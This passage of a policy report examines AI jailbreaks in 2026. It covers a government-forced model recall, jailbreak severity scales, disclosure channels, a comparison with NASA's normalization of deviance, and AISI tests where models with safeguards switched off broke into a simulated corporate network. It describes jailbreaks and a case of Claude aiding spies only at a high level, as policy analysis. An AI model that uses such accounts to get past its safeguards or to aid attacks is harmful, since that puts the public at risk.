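Timing probably explains more of it. OpenAI hadn't yet released Sol to the public, so it could agree to a delay without taking anything from its customers. AISI had reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI during testing, and the company had time to work on them. Amazon's finding reached a cabinet secretary when Fable 5 was already on sale, and officials demanded action within hours. OpenAI had also just seen its main rival lose its two best products, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

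The two companies differed more in how much officials trusted them than in whether they talked to the government early. Anthropic had also done that and says it got approval, so early talks can't be the full explanation. By June the administration had already clashed with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract and over who could use Mythos. When Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, officials took this as a sign of carelessness.

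### No agreed threshold

The shutdown showed that a government can stop tolerating jailbreaks within a day, even when the company had warned of them in advance. It also showed that there was no agreement on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The executive order directing agencies to build a framework for vetting models was only ten days old when Lutnick sent his letter.

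If there had been a published threshold, Anthropic could have checked Amazon's finding against it before officials called, and the two sides could have argued about evidence rather than attitude. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions require clear rules and consistent standards. But a threshold wouldn't have settled everything, because the two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak had unlocked.

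The government let Fable 5 return to sale without requiring that it be free of undiscovered jailbreaks. The terms were a fix for one technique and a larger role for officials in future releases. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to find more jailbreaks in the model, including some harmful ones.

It is uncertain whether the government could lawfully do the same again. Customers use Fable 5 remotely, without receiving a copy, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But Anthropic had hours to comply and faced criminal penalties, while a court challenge could have taken months. OpenAI then held Sol back from the public without being ordered to.

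## How are jailbreaks graded, and when do they stop a release?

Researchers report more software flaws than companies can fix at once, so security teams rank them. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026, it proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, described the proposal as a sign that AI companies had concluded, as people who manage software flaws already had, that a problem nobody can eliminate has to be ranked.

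Nearly every model can be jailbroken, so asking whether a model can be is no longer very useful. A shared scale would let a developer and a government discuss how much a particular jailbreak matters.

### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only cyber misuse. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

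Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and published exploits. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower. If a model lists 100 possible flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the five.

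Breadth is the number of targets or tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, can score zero.

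Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. One jailbreak might produce exploits that impress a professional but take hours of careful prompting. Another might work for anyone who pastes in a paragraph but give them only what a beginner could look up.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix it soon.

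Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would be graded CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of what it unlocked is right, but would score high for capability gain if David Sacks's account is right. The two sides would still have had to agree on how to test the jailbreak.

### The industry's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers cyber jailbreaks and has four components. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* called the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

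| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope |
| How easily an attack could follow | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4, for expert-level output with severe consequences | 3, for a model about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
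| Zero for breadth or scope | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum scores each of the four components from zero to three and gives capability gain extra influence, as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. If graders simply added the scores, a popular trick that barely helps attackers might get 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 10 out of 12. A jailbreak that gave a moderately skilled person the model's full hacking ability might also total 10, with 3 for gain, 3 for scope and 2 for each of the others. Anthropic's draft does add the scores, and capability gain overrides the others only when it is zero. Graders can correct a total only if it is too low.

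The Forum also chose a different standard for the top score, a three. Graders compare the jailbroken model with other tools when deciding whether to give a zero, but with the same model's unrestricted abilities when deciding whether to give a three. A complete jailbreak of a mediocre model could therefore meet the standard for a three while adding only a little to what attackers already have.

Kumari reported in *Explained* that the Forum planned to test its framework on different jailbreaks and had invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

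Microsoft, a Forum member, takes a somewhat different view of severity. According to Kumari, it thinks companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or set off automated actions. The same jailbreak may do little damage in a chatbot with no tools but a lot in one that can read customer records. The Forum's four components describe the technique, so a business would have to consider its own systems separately.

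Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, had already argued that the risk from a model depends on whether attackers adopt it and how much damage they could do with it, as well as on its abilities. In the paper's tests, leading models complied with most realistic requests for cyber assistance but gave only moderately accurate answers.

Some older scoring methods don't consider alternatives at all. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme run by Mozilla, scores a jailbreak out of ten with this formula:

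10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F)

V is the share of AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models, S is the share of harmful subjects it works on, and F is how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a technique that affects models from three of five companies, seven of ten models in all, works on two of three subjects, and gets 80% for its output, for a score of 6.95. The technique would get the same score if everything it unlocked were already in a public library, but it would then score zero on Anthropic's scale.

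### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in software that many Java programs used to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and defenders around the world rushed to fix it in December 2021.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, the jailbreak would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw then. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

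A low grade is reasonable for Log4Shell today. Other tools can now find the flaw, and defenders have learned to look for it and repair it, but only the defenders' work makes anyone safer. If five companies' models could all be jailbroken to find a flaw that nobody has found yet, each jailbreak would add little to the other four, so each could get a low grade. But defenders still wouldn't know about the flaw, and attackers would have five ways to find it.

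### When every model improves

A company deciding which jailbreaks to fix first has a strong reason to grade them only by the risk they add. If an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, blocking it mostly inconveniences defenders. Anthropic also uses this reasoning to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix the ones that many of those models could find. Fable 5 is therefore allowed to give more help as its competitors improve.

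The grade can stay low while the danger grows. Suppose a jailbroken model can complete 30% of a set of serious attacks and the best alternative can complete 20%. Two years later, the figures are 80% and 78%. The model's advantage has shrunk from ten percentage points to two, so its capability gain looks smaller. But someone who jailbreaks it can now complete more than twice as many of the attacks. Tom's Hardware noted that a zero in 2028 probably won't mean the same thing as a zero in 2026.

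Companies that decide separately can also leave a shared danger in place. Suppose ten companies sell equally capable models, and a jailbreak of any one of them can help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers. Fixing one jailbreak leaves nine alternatives, so each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing to what the attacker can already do. If none of them fixes its jailbreak, the attacker keeps an ability that the companies could have removed by acting together.

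A jailbreak's grade depends heavily on what counts as an alternative. The Forum's comparison includes the black market and models with fewer safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Grok 4.5, for example, was cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. If graders count a jailbroken Grok as an alternative, poor safeguards at one company will lower the grades of jailbreaks at all the others, whereas the grades will stay higher if they count only what Grok does without a jailbreak.

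The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. The new framework offers one, but companies' agreement on a moving baseline doesn't answer the objection to using one.

Graders could keep comparing each jailbreak with current tools to decide which to fix first, and add a second score that compares it with the tools available on a fixed date. If the first score stayed level while the second rose, that would suggest jailbroken models across the industry had become more dangerous. Graders would also have to allow for improvements in defence, because Log4Shell would look critical forever if measured against the tools of November 2021.

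### FAR.AI's floor

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its test results in July 2026, instead defines attacks that any leading model should be able to withstand. According to the organisation's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a model that fails can be broken with publicly documented techniques that other leading developers already defend against.

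This baseline also moves, giving a developer more reason to improve its defences as competitors improve theirs. The Forum's baseline has the opposite effect, because better alternatives for attackers reduce a jailbreak's capability gain and give the developer less reason to fix it. xAI could argue that a jailbroken Grok adds nothing to what attackers can get elsewhere, but under FAR.AI's standard that would not excuse leaving it open to a well-known attack.

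The standard is deliberately modest, and FAR.AI acknowledges that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, held up in FAR.AI's tests but not in AISI's. The standard can identify a developer that has neglected ordinary precautions, but it can't show that a highly capable model is safe to release. FAR.AI also can't block the release of a model that fails.

### What a developer has to show before release

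Anthropic's draft doesn't link any severity level to a delayed launch or a recall. Kumari describes the Forum's ratings mainly as a way to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Release decisions depend on other documents, most of which the companies write themselves.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. As the Frontier Model Forum explained in February 2026, a company using such a policy first sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If testing shows a model has reached one and could enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards. A jailbreak therefore matters to the release decision only if the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards and the jailbreak makes them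 inadequate.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company could release a model with "High" capability. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group reviewed the safeguards and made a recommendation to the company's leadership, which made the decision. The framework set no maximum number of jailbreaks and no minimum number of hours a model had to resist attack, so much was left to judgement.

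Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, came closer to setting a test for jailbreaks. For models above certain thresholds, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. A model with a reliable universal jailbreak would probably have failed this test, but a model with only a narrow one could have passed. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

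Both documents also let the company lower its requirements in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger might be small in such a case. The baseline problem could therefore affect whether a company releases a model, as well as how quickly it fixes a jailbreak.

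The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define what level of risk is acceptable and to release a model only if it meets their criteria. Their safeguards must also be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks, though the code sets no pass mark for jailbreak tests. The AI Act behind the code is binding, and from August 2026 it lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model.

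METR (2025) published a sample policy based mainly on this chapter and partly on SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. An earlier version called for independent assessments before and after release, as well as deadlines for reporting serious incidents. METR said it didn't believe the 2025 sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company could apparently adopt much of what regulators ask for and still leave risks too high.

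SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it sets no limit on how easily people can jailbreak a model. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force a model offline over a jailbreak. Those controls contain no test for jailbreaks either.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would replace companies' own thresholds with a common hazard scale. Federal agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check compliance. The requirements wouldn't fall as dangerous capabilities spread, just as a laboratory that handles a deadly virus can't relax its precautions because another laboratory has the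 virus too. But officials would have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Who hears about a jailbreak

A grade is useful only if the person who finds a jailbreak can report it to someone able to fix it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run confidential bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks. Researchers must apply to join and must accept grades based on criteria they can't see.

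Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened up because the Fable 5 shutdown put pressure on it to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. They would like it to be as open about biological and chemical ones.

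Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but found no way to describe a jailbreak technique and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

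Some secrecy is justified, because a researcher who publishes a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it also gives it to criminals. Software researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months and then published it. The bounty agreements have no such end date, and they leave it unclear whether a researcher can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but be free to notify governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed.

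Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can score zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it means a confidentiality agreement can lower a jailbreak's severity grade before anyone has fixed it. Developers already have a reason to give low grades, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Legal scholars have also warned that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from documenting their models' risks, since the records could help prove negligence.

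Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page dates its members' information-sharing agreement to March 2025. The Forum's June 2026 testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not among them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

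They also propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade jailbreaks by one standard, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. Researchers from several US universities took a step in this direction in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. AI companies don't have to take part.

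## Is the acceptance of jailbreaks a normalization of deviance?

A severity grade lets a company record that it knows about a jailbreak and has decided to accept it. NASA kept similar records about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied those records for years and concluded that NASA had gradually come to treat a dangerous fault as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely. She called this process the normalization of deviance, and some critics see it in the AI industry too.

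### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Engineers often found damaged rings after flights, but NASA kept flying. The presidential commission that investigated the accident suggested that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she began with the same theory but abandoned it when she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's own rules.

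The records showed the same sequence of decisions from launch to launch. Engineers found damage, flagged it as a possible danger, analysed it, declared it an acceptable risk and let the shuttle fly. When the shuttle returned safely, that decision became a precedent. The engineers then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted, so they accepted more and more of it. The engineers who objected to Challenger's last launch had written the risk assessments that supported the earlier ones.

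Strong words also lost their force. "Catastrophe" was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, so when an engineer warned of catastrophe in a 1985 memo, his colleagues read it as a routine classification. To convey real worry, people talked about having "a bad day".

NASA did not hide the risk either. Before the first shuttle flight, it wrote a procedure called "The Acceptable Risk Process", which required engineers to decide whether to accept the risks that remained after they had done everything they could. After severe O-ring damage in 1985, managers required an extra review before each launch. The booster project's manager then signed a waiver for every remaining flight before Challenger, although the O-rings had not been fixed.

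NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which it lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam had come off one part of the fuel tank on 10% of the flights with visible evidence. Vaughan recalls in *System Effects* that, days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said "We were comfortable with it".

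Her account suggests four questions about jailbreaks. Did AI developers have a standard? Did they lower it? Did they justify lowering it by pointing to a lack of harm? And do warnings now have less effect?

### Rehberger's diagnosis

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in an essay in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay and quoted its main argument. Language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read. Companies still let models take actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax and may stop having a person check those actions. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

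Willison had long worried about the same thing. He asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm serious enough to make headlines.

Both men are writing mainly about prompt injection and about people who trust a model's output too much, and Vaughan's concept fits those problems well. For example, a company might let an AI agent send emails only if an employee approves each one. After 200 harmless emails, the employee stops reading them. The company has then dropped its standard because nothing bad had happened.

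Accepting jailbreaks is harder to classify as a normalization of deviance. Rehberger objects to misplaced trust, but a developer that assumes somebody will jailbreak its model has already stopped trusting the model to refuse. That assumption can lead the developer to add other safeguards or to stop worrying.

### Did developers lower a standard?

O-ring damage departed from how NASA expected the shuttle to perform. OpenAI, however, expected jailbreaks from the start and never promised a chatbot that was immune to them, so a jailbreak isn't in itself a departure from the company's standard.

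But OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that more dangerous models would need safeguards with "extremely high degrees of reliability". In 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol after AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI never said how reliable the safeguards had to be in numbers, so we can't tell whether Sol fell short of the earlier standard. NASA's first decision to accept O-ring damage set a numerical limit, which made it possible to see how later decisions built on it. Without a number, a company could gradually move far from its original standard before its own staff noticed.

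In one respect, the trend is the opposite of NASA's. The O-ring damage that NASA accepted grew over time, whereas the time AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak rose from minutes to hours between the two models they compared. But the models have also become more capable. If a jailbreak becomes ten times harder to find but lets an attacker do a hundred times more damage, the risk may still rise.

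The clearest example of a lowered standard is Anthropic's decision to exempt eligible businesses from its 30-day record-keeping rule, less than three months after introducing the rule. Like a NASA waiver, the exemption is a documented and supposedly temporary exception to a safety rule, although Anthropic kept its other layers of protection. The comparison will be stronger if Anthropic keeps extending the exemption to new models, as it did with Fable 5.2, while the replacement system remains unfinished.

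### What developers give as their reasons

Developers defend their releases mainly by arguing that their safeguards limit what a jailbreak can do. OpenAI argues that a severe attack takes many steps and that its safeguards can interrupt them. Anthropic argues that its safety margin keeps most jailbreaks away from the worst capabilities. These arguments may be wrong, but they don't depend on past releases having caused no harm, and they would make sense even for a company's first model.

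Commercial pressure is a better explanation for the record-keeping exemption, which followed complaints from customers. It also mattered at NASA, where managers and engineers considered it normal to compromise between safety, cost and schedule. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, NASA lost expensive boosters at sea, while O-ring erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences".

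AI developers face a similar imbalance. A false positive annoys a paying customer immediately, and thousands of false positives can drive people to a competitor. A jailbreak usually does the developer little damage unless it leads to serious harm. A company that responds sensibly to each complaint could end up with weaker safeguards without ever deciding to weaken them.

Two other arguments come closer to the pattern Vaughan described. When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic warned that a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases across the industry. That may be a good reason to reject the rule, but it doesn't show that the industry's models are safe. Severity scales rate each jailbreak relative to other tools available at the time, so the danger companies accept can rise without anyone deciding to accept more.

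### Have warnings lost their force?

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so another such result doesn't help anyone choose between them. It may also sound routine, much as the label "catastrophe" did when it covered 700 parts. OpenAI reported AISI's findings on Sol in a long system card and released the model soon afterwards.

But some warnings still prompt a strong response. Amazon's report of a much narrower jailbreak led to Fable 5's shutdown within days. Government officials were alarmed, while Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Anthropic may have been right, but Vaughan's work is a reason not to rely too heavily on insiders' calm. NASA's engineers had spent years analysing the O-rings and sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

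### The case for ordinary security practice

Many security professionals would not consider the acceptance of jailbreaks deviant. Every large program contains undiscovered flaws, and companies release programs anyway. They look for the flaws, measure how serious they are, publish fixes and use other controls to limit the damage. On this view, AI developers act responsibly when they do the same with jailbreaks, and it was never realistic to expect them to prevent every one.

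In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may look just like an ordinary message about a deadline. The model never sees the web page, so it can't tell what the email is for. To rule out helping with phishing, it would have to refuse to write any emails.

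They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use what it produces. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites, for instance, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also think testing whether people can misuse a model is pointless, since the answer is "always yes". Testers should instead find out what new things attackers can do with it, so that defenders have time to prepare.

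Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss misuse that requires no jailbreak, and they describe jailbreaks as "potentially fixable". Their essay therefore supports tolerating jailbreaks only indirectly. If people can misuse even a model that always refuses what it should, then making a model impossible to jailbreak would not make it safe. A developer that tolerates jailbreaks gives up some protection, but it could not have guaranteed safety anyway.

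The argument is strongest where good outside defences already exist. Email providers, for example, have spent decades improving theirs. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. Nobody designed these difficulties to stop an attacker, and a model good enough at coaching people through laboratory work could reduce them, whereas it would not disable an email scanner.

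*AI safety is not a model property* makes exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. OpenAI and Anthropic now use both kinds, so the two essays differ less in practice than their titles suggest.

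### What NASA's paperwork did not prevent

NASA could have defended itself much as a software company would, because it expected flaws, measured and recorded them, and reviewed them before every launch. Good documentation is therefore not enough to show that an organisation has avoided the normalization of deviance.

It matters more whether someone outside the organisation can see the problem and object. Vaughan found that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and couldn't run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious. In the reviews before each launch, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because NASA's structure obscured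 the danger even though nobody was hiding it.

Outsiders can test AI developers' safeguards, which is an important difference from NASA, where nobody outside the agency could test an O-ring in flight. Anyone can open an account and try to jailbreak a chatbot, and FAR.AI can publish embarrassing results about xAI without the company's permission.

But outsiders get the least information about safeguards against the most serious harms. Researchers who report biological jailbreaks to OpenAI or Anthropic must keep them secret. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Sol's safeguards, and AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but it may leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has lowered its standards.

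Repairs can also create false confidence. NASA's engineers would fix a joint after a damaged flight, and after several undamaged flights they would believe they understood the problem. OpenAI likewise blocked its own best jailbreak of Sol, but AISI's success in every round is better evidence of how many other jailbreaks remain.

### What 10,000 uneventful jailbreaks would show

Suppose people have used 10,000 jailbreaks and none has caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance of catastrophe per jailbreak is probably below 3 in 10,000. But this record can't quite rule out a chance that high, and at that rate the next 10,000 jailbreaks would have a 95% probability of causing at least one catastrophe.

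NASA had much less evidence than this. It had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle before Challenger's last flight. To find the highest risk per flight that is still reasonably compatible with that record, we solve:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.117, so the record was compatible with a 12% chance of disaster on every flight.

Both calculations also assume that future attempts will resemble past ones, but Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than earlier ones. Engineers at the company that built the boosters used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F (12°C). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C). Safe launches in warmer weather were little evidence of how the rubber would behave in the cold.

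For jailbreaks, the conditions that matter most are who is attacking and what the model can do. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot are hobbyists, testers or ordinary criminals. If only ten of the 10,000 jailbreaks came from people who wanted to kill thousands, then only ten attempts tested the danger we care about. If all ten failed, the upper limit on such a person's chance of success would still be about 26%, even if the model never became more capable.

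A more capable model also changes the odds. Suppose a catastrophic attack has 20 steps, the attacker relies on the model for all of them, and one failure ruins the attempt. If each step works with probability q, the whole attack works with probability q^20.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all 20 work | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 0.001% |
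| 70% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% |

If the model's success rate at each step rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of a successful attack rises more than 800-fold. But ten attempts would still almost certainly all fail, so someone who looked only at the outcomes would see no change. If the rate then rises to 90% in two equal improvements, a catastrophe within ten attempts is more likely than not.

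These numbers are invented, and real attackers can retry a failed step or get help elsewhere. Some steps depend on money, equipment or luck, which a better chatbot can't supply. The table shows only that when an attack needs many things to go right, a long period without disasters can end suddenly. Testing how well a model performs each step would give much earlier warning than waiting for attacks, which is a good reason to follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about red-teaming.

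### How people read near misses

People also tend to feel safer after a lucky escape than the evidence justifies. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure, apparently because they were judging the outcome more than the decisions.

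A second set of studies tested how this affects later choices. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less risky to them.

Some reassurance after a safe mission can be rational. Suppose you think a mission has either a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster and consider the two equally likely. Your overall estimate is 5.5%. A safe mission is slightly more likely if the true chance is 1%, so seeing one should lower your estimate, but only to 5.3%. If you already know the true chance, a safe mission shouldn't change your estimate.

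The effect also depends on how people interpret a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with the cases of a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. It found that people underestimate later danger when they see near misses as "disasters that did not occur" (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*), but are more likely to take precautions when they see them as disasters that almost happened.

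These experiments did not involve AI companies, and people who test safeguards for a living may be less easily reassured. But NASA staff took part in the rating study and still treated near misses much like successes.

Tinsley and colleagues exclude last-minute rescues from their definition, and the same distinction helps in judging the record on jailbreaks. If a classifier blocks an attack, a safeguard has worked, and the developer can take some reassurance from that. If an attack fails because the model invented a password, as Claude sometimes did for the spies it helped in 2025, the victim was lucky, and a better model may not make the same mistake. Luck also played a part when a researcher found a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon and sent it to xAI, since someone unwilling to report it could have found it instead. A company that counts all of these as incidents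 without serious harm will overestimate how well its safeguards work.

### Where the label fits

The industry probably did lower its standard for crude jokes and petrol-bomb instructions because little harm followed. Microsoft and Meta once withdrew chatbots over embarrassing answers, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT online. The change was mostly a sensible correction. Calling it a normalization of deviance implies that the old standard was worth keeping, but withdrawing a useful product over a rude answer protected few people.

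The label "normalization of deviance" doesn't fit xAI's record very well either. NASA's staff followed demanding procedures and talked themselves into accepting more risk. When FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, xAI seemed not to have set up some of the safeguards its competitors already had, which looks more like neglect than gradual drift. A minimum standard set from outside the company would probably do more to correct neglect than a better understanding of how careful organisations go wrong.

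OpenAI's handling of cyber jailbreaks comes closest to the sequence at NASA. AISI found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI fixed it, AISI found another, and OpenAI released Sol while AISI expected more to turn up. But one release doesn't establish a pattern, and OpenAI's reasons for releasing Sol didn't depend on a lack of past harm. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if it later defended a more capable model with the same weakness on the grounds that nothing terrible had happened with Sol.

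There is less sign of drift in biology, where OpenAI and Anthropic generally block requests more strictly. But the lack of disasters so far should reassure us least in this area, because few people have seriously tried to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and earlier models were weaker than those on sale now.

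## What follows as jailbreaks unlock more dangerous capabilities?

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result suggests what someone could get from them with a jailbreak that left their abilities intact. It doesn't show what the public versions will do for an ordinary customer.

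### What is behind the safeguards now

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a firm that does sensitive commercial research, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research department's Windows computers.

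AISI's earlier networks contained a planted route for an attacker to find, but its hardened cyber range didn't. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the models received only a goal, with no other guidance. They formed hypotheses about how the network worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
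|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. After twelve straight successes, its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. As recently as May, AISI's best result was on a much easier network. Claude Mythos Preview solved that weakly defended network in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

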